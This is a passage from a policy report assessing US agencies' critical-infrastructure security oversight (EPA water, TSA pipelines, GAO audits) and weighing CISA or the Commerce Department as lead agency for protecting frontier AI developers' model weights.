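The recommendation is still open. GAO reported that, as of July 2026, DHS expected to carry it out by March 31, 2027, two years after its original target date. DHS blames the delay on the White House review of NSM-22 and says that agencies cannot develop sector risk assessments until the review ends.

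This is a poor reason to leave a template unfinished. The duty to assess risk does not depend on NSM-22, and CISA was already showing agencies a scoring method in late 2024. A page explaining how to estimate likelihood would be useful under almost any policy, though it may be reasonable to wait before asking agencies for new assessments that a revised policy could make obsolete.

Pendleton and colleagues argued in December 2026 that infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than anyone is learning to manage its risks. They compare this to how utilities connected their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. The only assessments GAO has graded describe AI as it was in January 2024.

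### Using AI and building it

Even perfect assessments would have revealed little about the security of frontier AI developers, because the order had the SRMAs assess companies that use AI. A different section made the Commerce Department responsible for companies that build it. Commerce was to require developers of the most powerful models to report who held the model weights, how they guarded the weights, how they protected their training runs from sophisticated attackers, and how the models had performed in safety tests. The revocation of the order ended that instruction too.

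DHS made a similar distinction in its November 2024 framework on AI in critical infrastructure, which has recommendations for each layer of the supply chain. These layers include cloud and computing providers, AI developers, and infrastructure owners and operators, according to Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2024).

An electric utility that buys an AI product needs to know whether it will fail, whether an attacker can fool it, and whether staff can run the grid without it. The utility may never hold the model's weights. A frontier developer does hold them, so it needs to know which employees and machines can reach them, whether an insider could steal them, and whether anyone would notice a foreign intelligence service already inside the network.

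CISA's three categories of AI risk help little with these questions. A spy who copies a model's weights is not using AI to attack infrastructure or relying on a fault in the model's design. The remaining category, attacks on AI systems, comes closest, but CISA defined it as attacks on systems that support infrastructure, and its example was manipulating those systems into doing harm. An agency could have completed every section of the template without considering theft.

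In 2024 CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reported on a workshop about AI in critical infrastructure, which found that managing cyber risk and managing AI risk take skills that are "similar but not identical". Many infrastructure operators lacked the AI expertise they would need. The workshop also found that AI security, unlike cybersecurity, had no established channel for sharing information, and it suggested that SRMAs use the existing industry centers. An agency that built such a channel for utilities could probably extend it to AI developers, but it would also need useful information to send them. Developers already know far more about their own models than any SRMA does. They are more likely to lack knowledge of how state attackers work.

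If any of the 17 assessments dealt with AI developers, it was probably CISA's assessment of the information technology sector. GAO gave it the same grades as CISA's assessment of the dams sector. But GAO did not grade the substance of the assessments, so the matching grades are not evidence that CISA understood AI companies and AI in dams equally well.

The audit also left out a problem that arises only with developers. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the executive order of June 2026, provides for developers to voluntarily give the government access to frontier models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The access is subject to conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. An agency that took part would itself have secrets to protect from the same foreign states,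 and an assessment of how dams or hospitals use AI does not show whether it could protect them.

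## Water and pipelines: the effect of authority and specialist staff

In 2023, EPA tried to make cybersecurity reviews of drinking water systems compulsory, but gave up seven months later. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) imposed binding rules on oil and gas pipelines in 2021, after a ransomware attack cut off fuel to much of the East Coast, but it had to rewrite its main set of rules a year later.

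### Voluntary security for 170,000 water systems

GAO counts about 153,000 drinking water systems and 16,500 wastewater systems in the United States. The total includes schools, campgrounds and other places with their own supply, which is probably why it is so much higher than the roughly 70,000 utilities that Brooks and colleagues counted. About 80 percent of the drinking water systems that supply communities year-round together serve only 8 percent of the population. The law requires utilities to provide clean water but mostly leaves cybersecurity up to them, so they tend to spend on other needs first when money is short.

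In 2014 EPA told the president that existing water laws gave it enough authority to set cybersecurity requirements. It chose a voluntary approach instead and said it could reconsider if utilities did not widely adopt the main protections. Ten years later, GAO found that EPA had never assessed whether the voluntary approach was working.

Few utilities had used EPA's help. By March 2024, its contractor had assessed the cybersecurity of 191 systems. Over about 17 months, EPA received 24 requests for help from water systems. People from more than 3,000 systems attended training, but that was only about 2 percent of the sector. EPA was the only SRMA to tell GAO that it tracked its own effectiveness, but it had no target for how many systems should use these services.

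The EPA also could not measure the water sector's security directly, because utilities and their associations opposed supplying the data. In December 2023, EPA officials said they had no viable way to get it.

One binding requirement came from a 2018 law, under which drinking water systems that serve more than 3,300 people must assess their risks, including cyberattacks, and prepare emergency plans. The law covers just over 10,000 systems and no wastewater plants. It does not require EPA to collect or approve the assessments. EPA has the power to ask for copies, but officials were reluctant to hold them because someone could then request them under the Freedom of Information Act.

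EPA had little money for any of this. It received $11.8 million for its SRMA duties in fiscal year 2023, or about $70 per system in the sector. It asked for about $4 million and six more staff for cybersecurity in its 2023 and 2024 budgets, but Congress had provided neither as of GAO's August 2024 report.

### The 2023 inspection memorandum

Most states run the federal drinking water program themselves and periodically inspect each water system's equipment and operations. On March 3, 2023, EPA issued a memorandum telling these states to evaluate cybersecurity during the inspections. EPA interpreted the existing inspection rules as covering cybersecurity, so it did not write a new regulation.

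Several states, led by Missouri, sued in April, arguing that EPA had exceeded its authority. Two national water associations joined them and complained of new administrative and financial burdens. In July the court suspended the memorandum while it considered the case. EPA withdrew the memorandum on October 11 and encouraged states to carry out the reviews voluntarily.

The memorandum shows the risk of stretching an old rule to avoid the slower process of writing a new one. EPA officials told GAO in March 2024 that they still believed they could issue cybersecurity regulations through ordinary rulemaking. Because the memorandum never properly took effect, it does not show whether mandatory inspections would have made water systems safer.

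Even if EPA had won in court, it would have had a staffing problem, because state inspectors would have had to do the work. In October 2023, an association of state regulators surveyed its members about water cybersecurity, and about a third of the 25 states that responded had no program. Some state inspectors would have had no more expertise than EPA's own small staff, and possibly less.

### What EPA has done since

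In an August 2024 report, GAO criticized EPA for not having assessed risk across the whole sector or written a strategy based on such an assessment. The law had required the assessment since 2021. EPA had studied threats, weaknesses and consequences separately but had never combined them. A senior CISA official said that EPA had not told CISA its priorities. GAO recommended that EPA do the assessment, write the strategy, review its legal powers and have outside experts review its risk assessment software for utilities.

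EPA moved fairly quickly on the first two. It issued a risk assessment and a plan in January 2025, and GAO has closed both recommendations. But the plan described success only in broad, qualitative terms. EPA intends to add numerical measures in later versions, possibly using voluntary data from utilities, which have refused to provide such information before.

EPA's conclusions in the legal review were less reassuring than those it reached in 2014. It found that wastewater plants and small drinking water systems had no duty to assess their cyber risks, and that its powers under the water laws to fill this gap were significantly limited. The gap remained when GAO testified to Congress on May 21, 2026.

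Attacks had continued in the meantime. In November 2023, a group affiliated with Iran hacked a Pennsylvania water system, and workers had to stop pumping at one station and then run it by hand. In April 2026, EPA, CISA and other agencies warned that Iran-affiliated groups were targeting equipment that water systems commonly use.

GAO told Congress that it was too early to say how much EPA's work would improve the sector's security. The plan depends on utilities choosing to take part and on help from CISA. The administration has proposed cutting CISA's budget for working with industry by about 65 percent.

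### TSA's pipeline staff before 2021

TSA had much stronger powers. The act that created it in 2001 gave it responsibility for the security of all transportation, including pipelines. In 2007, Congress told it to regulate pipeline security if it thought regulations were appropriate. TSA instead issued voluntary guidelines in 2011 and reviewed companies' security with their consent.

The Transportation Security Administration's pipeline office was small, and its staffing changed abruptly, according to figures that GAO published in December 2018 and updated in July 2021.

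| Date | Staff in TSA's pipeline security office |
|---|---|
| Fiscal years 2010 and 2011 | 13 |
| Fiscal years 2012 and 2013 | 14 |
| Fiscal year 2014 | 1 |
| Fiscal years 2015 to 2018 | 6 |
| June 2021 | 34 |

TSA reviewed no pipeline company's security policies in fiscal year 2014. Officials blamed the decline in reviews around that time on budget cuts that restricted travel and on a reorganization that moved the work elsewhere. The number of reviews later recovered, and TSA completed 23 in the first ten months of fiscal year 2018. It needed 46 reviews to cover the 100 pipeline systems it considered most critical.

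The reviewers' knowledge was a separate problem. Six of the ten pipeline operators GAO interviewed, and three of the five industry associations, thought that a lack of cyber expertise might keep TSA from fully assessing companies' cybersecurity. Ten operators are too few to represent the industry, but TSA had never written a plan showing what skills it needed, so it could not use one to answer the concern.

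TSA chose which companies to review mainly by ranking the 100 systems by risk. It had last calculated the ranking in 2014, using 2010 figures for how much each pipeline carried. It gave every pipeline the same threat score because it lacked the information to tell them apart. The ranking also included no measure of cyber weaknesses, so TSA had no basis for judging which pipeline a hacker could most easily shut down.

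Operators also decided for themselves which of their facilities were critical, and TSA inspected only those. The operators of at least 34 of the top 100 systems said they had no critical facilities. TSA officials defended this by saying that operators knew their systems best and that the companies reporting no critical facilities had enough backup capacity. Three of the ten operators suspected that some companies were taking advantage of vague criteria.

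DHS agreed to all ten of GAO's recommendations but objected to the phrase "significant weaknesses", calling it "an unfortunate mischaracterization", according to E&E News' *TSA's oversight isn't ensuring pipeline security, GAO reports*. TSA clarified the criteria for critical facilities in December 2020, and by June 2021 it had carried out 12 of the 15 recommendations GAO had made in 2018 and 2019. The three it had not finished included adding cyber risks to the ranking.

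### Colonial Pipeline and the first directives

On May 7, 2021, Colonial Pipeline learned that criminals had put ransomware on its business network. The company disconnected the systems that controlled the pipeline to keep the attackers out, which stopped the flow of fuel. The shutdown lasted six days and caused gasoline shortages across the Southeast.

TSA's first directive took effect three weeks later, on May 28. It required operators of critical pipelines to report cyber incidents to CISA, appoint a coordinator whom TSA could reach at any hour, and compare their defenses with TSA's guidelines. Under the 2001 act, TSA can issue a directive without asking for public comment if it decides that transportation security requires immediate action. A board of officials from seven departments and agencies then has 30 days to ratify or reject the directive.

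On July 27, 2021, TSA Administrator Pekoske told the Senate that every company covered by the directive had complied (*Pipeline Security*). In two months, TSA had obtained a self-assessment from every operator it considered critical, while EPA had tried for years without success to get comparable information from water utilities. TSA could also protect the assessments from public release as sensitive security information.

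A second, much more technical directive took effect on July 26. It required operators to adopt specific protections against ransomware and other known threats, write a plan for recovering from an attack, and have their network design reviewed.

TSA was short of people who could write or enforce such rules. Its workforce assessment, completed in May 2021, found that it lacked staff with the right cybersecurity skills and needed 41 percent more people for its pipeline work. Pekoske put the pipeline staff at 39, up from six in 2018, but this included ten cybersecurity specialists who had not yet arrived. TSA therefore issued its most technical requirements before most of its specialists had started work.

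### The 2022 rewrite

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *TSA Revises Cybersecurity Requirements for "Critical" Pipelines and LNG Facilities* (2022) reports that critics thought the second directive too prescriptive, with deadlines that were too tight and little allowance for differences between facilities. It also says that TSA kept the text secret, which made it harder for companies to work together and for outsiders to scrutinize the rules.

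One requirement gave operators a fairly short time to reset the passwords on all their industrial systems. SecurityWeek explained that this is far harder on equipment that runs pumps and valves than on an office network. The directive allowed companies to propose alternatives, and they sent TSA more than 380 requests, according to a TSA fact sheet cited in FCW's *TSA revises cyber rules for pipelines* (2022). The requests reportedly overwhelmed TSA's cybersecurity team.

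The pipeline industry would probably have complained about almost any first set of binding rules, but TSA came to agree with its criticism. In *Impacts of Emergency Authority Cybersecurity Regulations on the Transportation Sector*, TSA officials Gorman and Lorincz (2024) conceded that the early approach was "too prescriptive" and had slowed companies' response to new threats. Experts from CISA had helped write the second directive, so general cybersecurity knowledge was evidently not enough. TSA also needed people who knew how pipelines operate, most of whom worked for the companies.

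The revised directive took effect on July 27, 2022. It sets the outcomes a company must achieve and lets the company propose how to achieve them in a plan it submits to TSA for approval. The company tests whether its measures work and reports the results every year. TSA inspects companies against their approved plans.

### What auditors have found since

In 2023 the DHS inspector general reviewed how TSA had enforced the 2021 directives. The news site HSToday reported that several operators had missed at least one requirement of the second directive, and that TSA could not easily identify which requirements were still unmet. TSA had no formal system for tracking compliance and had not followed up on the companies' assessments of their own defenses.

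Enforcement then seems to have improved. Gorman and Lorincz reported that TSA had completed its first inspections of all covered pipelines by May 2024. By October it had approved every company's security plan and 99 percent of the plans for testing the companies' security measures.

These figures show that companies did the required work and that TSA looked at it. It is less certain that pipelines are harder to attack. GAO's Sherman (2024), in *Surface Transportation*, told Congress that November that TSA still had no measure of how effective its work was in some areas, such as the security of internet-connected devices. The attack on Colonial must also have frightened other operators into spending more on security, so it would be hard to credit even a clear improvement to the directives alone.

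The directives are also temporary, lasting about a year each, and TSA has repeatedly renewed them. The inspector general recommended a permanent regulation. TSA aimed to publish one by September 2024 but published only a proposal, in November 2024.

### How far the lessons apply to AI developers

TSA's record suggests that binding authority can get companies to provide information and act quickly, even when the agency is short of experts. The shortage did lower the quality of TSA's rules. EPA's record is weaker evidence about authority because its sector is so much larger and poorer. TSA applied its directives only to operators it had designated as critical, while a water regulator with the same powers would still have faced thousands of small towns that could not afford new equipment.

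Because there are so few frontier AI developers, a small specialist staff could cover each one much more closely than TSA could cover pipelines. The ten specialists TSA was hiring in 2021 had about 100 critical pipeline systems to cover. An agency with ten specialists could assign two to each of five AI developers. It could also examine each developer's models and decide for itself which weights needed the most protection, whereas TSA let pipeline companies decide which of their facilities were critical.

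Specialists overseeing AI developers would need to know more than TSA's did. TSA could take many of its requirements from existing federal alerts about ransomware, and it sent staff to a national laboratory for training in industrial systems. Advice on protecting model weights from a foreign intelligence service is much less settled. Rules like TSA's revised ones would suit a technology that changes as fast as AI, since a developer could update its defenses without waiting for a new regulation. But they also let the company write the plan, and an agency without technical expertise might approve a weak one without noticing what it lacked.

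Many water utilities cannot afford better security, whereas a frontier developer can probably pay for most of what an agency would ask. The developer is more likely to resist measures that slow its research, such as limits on which employees can access the weights, than measures that are expensive. It could also afford a long lawsuit, so the lead agency should expect a challenge if it tried to regulate developers by reinterpreting a law written for another purpose, as EPA did.

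Confidentiality would matter even more for AI developers than for water utilities or pipelines, because a developer's plan for guarding its model weights would be very useful to anyone trying to steal them. EPA avoided holding utilities' assessments because it feared having to release them. An AI agency would need legal protection against disclosure, similar to TSA's, before it asked developers for such plans.

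The biggest difference between pipelines and AI may be what prompts an agency to act. TSA could have issued binding rules for pipelines long before 2021, but it relied on voluntary guidelines until drivers were lining up for gasoline. A theft of model weights might cause no such visible disruption, so emergency powers like TSA's would be of limited use, and an agency would probably need to set requirements for AI developers in advance.

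## CISA as lead agency for AI developers

CISA already leads half of the 16 sectors on its own and coordinates all of them, so making it the lead agency for AI developers would probably disrupt the existing system less than any other choice. However, CISA has lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025 and has had no Senate-confirmed director in that time.

### The proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation

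In *The Invisible Backbone*, Americans for Responsible Innovation's August 2026 proposal, Kelly and Maksimov urged the president to designate an AI sector in a national security memorandum and give it its own SRMA, but they did not say which agency that should be. Maksimov named CISA in an interview with Johnson. She said there were other options but that CISA made the most sense because of its statutory mission, its experience with eight other sectors and its background in security problems that cross sectors. She argued that AI will spread through finance, energy and government services, so its lead agency should already be able to coordinate across them.

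The best of these arguments is that CISA works across sectors. If a flaw in one widely used model let attackers into hospitals, banks and power companies at once, CISA could reach all three through channels it already runs, whereas the Energy Department shares threat information only with its own sector. If model weights were stolen, however, one company would need help, and it would need people who understood its systems more than it would need a coordinator.

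CISA's experience with other sectors is a weaker argument for making it the lead agency. CISA was years late with guidance for the other SRMAs, and its first template for assessing AI risk left out how likely each risk was. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center, told Johnson that CISA was well positioned to lead on AI. But he warned against adding another sector and telling it to work like the existing ones. He said those sectors, which CISA coordinates, were "all over the place in terms of how they're functioning".

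Kelly and Maksimov would give CISA several jobs, whichever agency became the SRMA. CISA and NIST would classify AI systems by how advanced they are, what they are for and what harm they could do, and the government would use these classifications to decide which companies belong in the sector. CISA and CAISI, the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, would publish minimum security standards for AI data centers. Congress could also direct CISA to set up a task force to audit the physical, digital and personnel security of those data centers and to develop enforceable standards with the companies.

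The audits are the job most relevant to protecting model weights, because developers keep weights in data centers and personnel security covers insiders who might steal them. The first two jobs pair CISA with a Commerce Department body that specializes in technical standards or AI testing, so Kelly and Maksimov may not have expected CISA to supply all the AI expertise itself.

### A place in the information technology sector

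The president may decide against creating a new sector for AI developers. In 2021, CISA proposed four tests for whether a group of companies should be a sector: the companies provide common functions to the economy, government or society; disrupting them would cause debilitating harm; existing rules and policies are failing to manage the risk; and the companies would benefit from the coordination that comes with being a sector.

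CISA also suggested evaluating space systems and the bioeconomy (industries based on biology, such as biotechnology) under these tests, but NSM-22 made neither a sector. Senior officials explained that space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one did not make sense, and that the risks to the bioeconomy were not unique enough. Kelly and Maksimov argue that AI, by contrast, would pass the tests because no regulator has authority to match AI's risks and other sectors have no equivalent of poisoned training data or stolen model weights.

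The paper's claims about the threats are well supported. But much of the paper shows how deeply AI has entered government, finance, energy and software, and the White House gave a similar reason for not making space a critical infrastructure sector. A president could conclude from the same evidence that AI belongs in the sectors that already use it.

In that case, the developers would probably go into the information technology sector, which may already include some of what they depend on. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, treated data centers as evolving parts of the communications and information technology sectors in his April 2026 testimony to a House subcommittee. CISA leads both sectors. Montgomery (2026) also made six recommendations for improving CISA's work with companies.

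Using the existing sector would avoid a new presidential memorandum and might avoid a fight between agencies over who should lead. CISA could start with the duties it already has. But a frontier developer would be one company among many software and hardware firms, most of which have no single file whose theft would matter to national security. The arrangement would not require CISA to hire anyone who knows how to protect model weights, or to spend more on the few companies that hold the most valuable ones.

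### ANCHOR-CI and the power to add companies

In March 2025, DHS abolished the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), the framework that exempted meetings of the coordinating councils from federal transparency rules. The same order ended the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, another federal advisory committee, according to Hogan Lovells' *CISA reevaluating its critical infrastructure public-private partnership*. DHS therefore lost both its general forum for infrastructure companies and a forum specific to AI.

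CISA told members that month that it would try to "get the same authorities through some other name". This took more than a year, during which several industry representatives told reporters that their sectors had stopped discussing some sensitive matters with the government, Smart Cities Dive reported. On July 1, 2026, DHS announced the replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). Its councils advise the Secretary of Homeland Security through the director of CISA.

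ANCHOR-CI allows four types of council:

- Sector councils, which keep the old pairing of a government council and an industry council for each sector.
- Cross-sector councils, which deal with the ways sectors depend on each other.
- Industry councils, for industries that span several sectors.
- Regional councils, for companies and governments in one part of the country.

CISA manages the councils, approves their proposed members and can appoint additional members. DHS set up ANCHOR-CI for two years and can renew it any number of times, for two years each time.

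An industry council could suit AI developers well because it would give them their own forum without requiring a new sector. Matt Hayden, the former DHS official, told Johnson that ANCHOR-CI also lets CISA quickly convene meetings about new threats and gives CISA's director the authority to add individual companies to existing sectors. If he is right, the director could add a frontier developer to the information technology sector without waiting for the president.

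Smart Cities Dive described a narrower power to approve and appoint council members. A seat on a sector's council may not amount to legal membership of the sector, which could matter when CISA decides who must report cyberattacks. On either reading, the director could offer a developer a seat but could not make it share anything.

The developer might also have good reason to stay quiet, because ANCHOR-CI lacks the liability protections that CIPAC had. Errol Weiss, the chief security officer of the healthcare industry's information-sharing center, said companies had relied on those protections to talk candidly about sensitive weaknesses. BSA, a software industry group, was more positive and expected faster sharing of threat information. Kolasky considered it an open question whether ANCHOR-CI would work better than the system it replaced.

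### What CISA can require

CISA can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies about the security of their networks. It has no similar power over private companies. Kelly and Maksimov have asked Congress to empower the executive branch to set security baselines for AI, which suggests that the executive branch lacks that authority.

The closest thing to such a power is the 2022 law on incident reporting, which also gives companies 24 hours to report ransom payments. Kelly and Maksimov want AI designated as a sector partly so that the law would cover AI companies. Congress gave CISA until October 2025 to finish the rule implementing the law, and CISA later extended that deadline to May 2026. It was still finalizing the rule in September, according to *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026).

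Reporting would be useful to a lead agency for AI developers, since an attack on one developer might be a warning to the others. But the rule would not set a standard for how well developers must protect their weights, and they could report only the thefts they had noticed.

CISA has also tried persuasion. Under the Biden administration, its Secure by Design campaign urged technology companies to build security into their products and switch on protective features by default. Hundreds of companies signed a pledge to make improvements in seven areas. Jeff Greene, a former senior CISA official, said the campaign was starting to have a real effect, although he had helped lead the agency at the time. The campaign's leading figures left in early 2025, and a year later CISA had done nothing more with it in public, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). A similar pledge on protecting model weights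 would be an obvious first step for CISA. There are so few frontier developers that it could check whether each one kept its promises.

### CISA's work on AI security

CISA had already begun working on AI when it appointed Lisa Einstein as its first chief AI officer in August 2024. Einstein had helped to write the agency's AI roadmap and to run the first exercise in which the government and companies rehearsed responding to an AI incident. She had also led a pilot program that tested how well AI tools could find flaws in software, according to Axios' *CISA names first-ever chief AI officer* (2024). CISA learned about using AI for defense from the pilot, but probably learned less about how to stop someone from copying a model.

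Einstein left in 2025. CISA had not replaced her by May 2026, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). Other AI security experts left in the same period. Anthropic says its model Mythos found thousands of serious software flaws, and other agencies received access to it before CISA did. One industry source described CISA as "at the table, not in the game" in the government's response to such models.

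A center for sharing intelligence about threats to AI security, which the White House ordered in 2025, is also unfinished. Nick Andersen, then CISA's top cybersecurity official and now its acting director, said in February 2026 that government and industry were still discussing the center and that he knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). CISA has long passed on warnings in other industries.

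The June 2026 executive order on advanced AI gave CISA more to do. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says that CISA, the Treasury Department and the National Security Agency are jointly responsible for setting up classified tests of AI models. CISA must also issue guidance on defending civilian agencies' networks and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools. Andersen said it would also help Treasury start a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. This supporting role is something of a demotion, because finding and warning about such vulnerabilities had been one of CISA's central jobs.

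Andersen has been confident about CISA's role. In a speech shortly after the order, he listed several areas of government work on AI security, including helping developers secure their models, and said that CISA would have a part in all of them (Cybersecurity Dive covered the speech). Such help is very close to the job of a lead agency. He did not say what it would consist of, and by then CISA had lost many of the people who would have given it.

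His confidence looked less justified by the autumn. The White House set up an AI task force meant to protect Americans from the technology's cybersecurity risks, but CISA was absent from public discussions of it (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). Experts told Geller that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure companies without CISA. CISA's new strategic plan, published in October, mentioned AI only briefly (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*).

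CISA knows more about foreign attackers than about AI. Companies look to it for warnings about hackers linked to China, and in 2026 it and the FBI helped utilities respond to attacks in at least 12 states, which some officials suspected Iran of carrying out. But those attackers wanted to disrupt services or to be able to do so later. An intelligence service that only wanted to copy a model's weights might behave quite differently once inside a network.

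CISA mostly passes on intelligence that other agencies collect. A frontier developer with cleared staff could join CISA's monthly classified briefings. CISA's role in the classified testing of models should also give some of its staff a closer view of what those models can do.

### The staff cuts and their reasons

CISA had roughly 3,300 employees before the cuts and about 2,200 after them, according to Nextgov/FCW's *House Democrats ask GAO to review CISA workforce cuts*. Most of the losses came by the middle of 2025, when nearly 1,000 people had left or been removed from active service. Some were laid off, some took buyouts, and DHS moved others elsewhere in the department, sometimes across the country and into unrelated work.

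The administration explains the cuts mainly by saying that CISA had strayed from its core mission of protecting networks and infrastructure. Madhu Gottumukkala, the acting director before Andersen, said that the agency had "sharpened its mission". Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Leader Prioritizes Threat Information Sharing* (2025) reported that in September 2025 he listed its priorities as defending critical infrastructure, supporting smaller businesses and local governments, and helping to share intelligence on cyber threats. The cuts were also part of a wider effort to shrink the federal workforce.

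Elections are also part of the explanation. In his first term, Trump fired CISA's first director, Chris Krebs, for rejecting his false claims that the 2020 election had been stolen. Republicans have also accused CISA of censoring conservatives when it flagged misinformation about elections and COVID-19 to social media companies. A source familiar with Trump's thinking told Axios that Trump associates the agency more with Krebs than with chemical plants or telephone networks.

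The cuts are relevant to whether CISA could help AI developers because they went beyond election work. CISA also lost people who worked on regional outreach, infrastructure security and strategic planning. The budget request for fiscal year 2027 would cut more staff from stakeholder engagement, which means keeping in touch with companies and other outside partners and is a large part of what an SRMA does. Weiss made much the same objection to the administration's argument, saying that CISA's core defensive work depends on its relationships with outsiders.

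The budget request would cut CISA's funding by as much as $707 million. Axios put the job losses at 766 full-time employees and Nextgov/FCW put them at roughly 870 positions. The figures may differ because some of the positions are vacant. House appropriators advanced a bill with about $400 million more than the White House requested, including $31 million for critical hires. By late summer the full House had not voted on the bill and the Senate had not released its own version, so CISA could not know how many people it could employ.

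In September 2026 CISA ended six free services that assessed companies' security, according to *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources* (Alger, 2026). These included reviews of resilience to cyberattacks, incident management, ransomware readiness and dependence on outside suppliers. CISA now points companies to a self-assessment questionnaire. Denis Calderone, an executive at the security company Suzu Labs, said that the people who had built the original tools did not consider the questionnaire equivalent. He also conceded that there was no public data on how many companies had used the assessments or what difference they had made.

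A frontier AI developer would have little need for these services. It can afford to hire better assessors than CISA could send, and a general review of ransomware defenses would not show whether a foreign spy could reach its weights. The cuts weaken one of the usual arguments for designating AI as a sector, that it would give companies access to free federal help. For frontier developers, the loss of experienced staff and working relationships probably matters more.

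On August 20, 2026, five House Democrats asked GAO to examine the effects of the cuts. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. James Walkinshaw (2026), they asked how CISA's workforce had changed over five years, which activities had suffered, and whether the agency's hiring plans matched its needs. They wrote that "little is known" about the effect on CISA's programs. GAO confirmed receiving the request and said it was deciding whether and when to do the work. A review would help settle whether CISA could take on AI developers, since most of the evidence so far comes from former officials, anonymous employees and industry groups that want the agency's services restored.

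### Trust after the cuts

CISA has a natural advantage in winning companies' trust because it mostly helps them and seldom punishes them. The cuts have made that advantage harder to use. An industry source told Axios that many of the remaining staff, including Andersen, were experienced, but that companies no longer knew whom to contact with information about threats. The same source thought CISA's employees had less freedom to work with industry than before. One employee told Cybersecurity Dive that the people CISA should be supporting did not trust it and were right not to.

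These complaints came from people who work with CISA on other industries, and frontier developers may not share them. They have large security teams and direct contacts in the White House, so losing a regional adviser would affect them less. But a developer that suspected a spy in its network would want to speak to someone it already knew and to be sure the conversation stayed private.

Several former officials still want CISA to have a larger role. Jen Easterly, who led the agency under Biden, said in May 2026 that CISA should be able to work with frontier AI companies and others to find and fix the most dangerous flaws in the country's infrastructure. Michael Daniel, a White House cyber coordinator under Obama, said that CISA would normally advise on how threats were changing but no longer had enough experienced people to do so. Neither addressed the theft of model weights in these remarks.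 Axios noted that some experts had doubted CISA's effectiveness even before the cuts, so restoring its old staffing might not be enough.

### Rebuilding the agency

The administration has partly changed course. In March 2026 Andersen announced plans to hire more than 300 people, and in June the Secretary of Homeland Security, Markwayne Mullin, promised to refill about 600 jobs. On September 9 Andersen said that CISA had hired about 250 recruits, who were waiting for security clearances (Smalley, 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*). These hiring plans seem to conflict with a budget request that would eliminate more positions than Mullin planned to fill.

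Andersen wants advisers who can move between industries from one day to the next rather than specialists in a single sector (Geller, 2026, *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers*). This makes sense for a short-staffed agency with eight sectors to cover, but it is the wrong approach for frontier AI. A generalist advising an AI developer could repeat the mistakes of TSA's second pipeline directive, which CISA's experts helped to write, and might slow the developer's research without making the model weights any safer.

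Andersen's other plans would suit AI developers better. He has said that CISA is shifting its focus from broad sectors to the "crown jewels", the systems that adversaries are most likely to attack and whose disruption would do the most harm (GovCIO Media, *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*). By November 2026, CISA had picked about 100 vital companies for talks about improving their security (Starks 2026, *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements*). Model weights would clearly belong on a list of what adversaries most want to steal, but a list based on disruption could leave them out. If CISA included frontier developers, it could start working with them without settling which sector they belong to.

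The new strategic plan sets a yearlong schedule for reviewing what CISA can do and reporting on its progress (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). A permanent director might change these plans. Trump's first nominee, Sean Plankey, withdrew earlier in 2026, and at the start of November some lawmakers and officials wanted to keep Andersen in charge beyond the legal time limit on his acting role (Starks, 2026, *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?*). Trump instead nominated Michael LoSapio, the chief information security officer of the data analysis company Palantir, whose Senate hearing was scheduled for November 19 (McKay, 2026, *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*).

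At Palantir, LoSapio protects a technology company that foreign states have reason to attack, which is useful experience for advising AI developers. Mullin told Congress that rebuilding CISA's workforce would take about 12 months, possibly longer, after the Senate confirmed a director. Even if the Senate confirmed LoSapio before the end of 2026, CISA would be rebuilding for most of 2027.

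## The Commerce Department as lead agency for AI developers

The Commerce Department leads none of the 16 sectors, but it probably knows frontier AI developers better than any of the agencies that lead one. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests their models under voluntary agreements. CAISI is part of NIST, whose security standards are voluntary for companies. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces export controls, which are legally binding.

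CAISI and NIST need companies to cooperate, while BIS can enforce export controls without their cooperation. In June 2026, Commerce used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most powerful models, so developers dealing with any of these agencies now have to consider the department's role as an enforcer as well as its role as a partner.

### CAISI's money and leadership

The Biden administration created CAISI as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025 and again in the autumn of 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

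EPA's SRMA budget was only slightly larger than CAISI's and had to cover every water system in the country. CAISI's $10 million comes to about $2 million for each of the five or so frontier developers, but CAISI already spends that money on testing models and writing guidance. Without new funds, the SRMA role would become a secondary duty. If an employee costs $250,000 a year including overheads, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing.

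CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 Commerce picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, but dropped him while he was still joining. It instead chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Fall resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, CyberScoop reported. In an August letter to Commerce, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, called the delay in finding a permanent director "dangerous".

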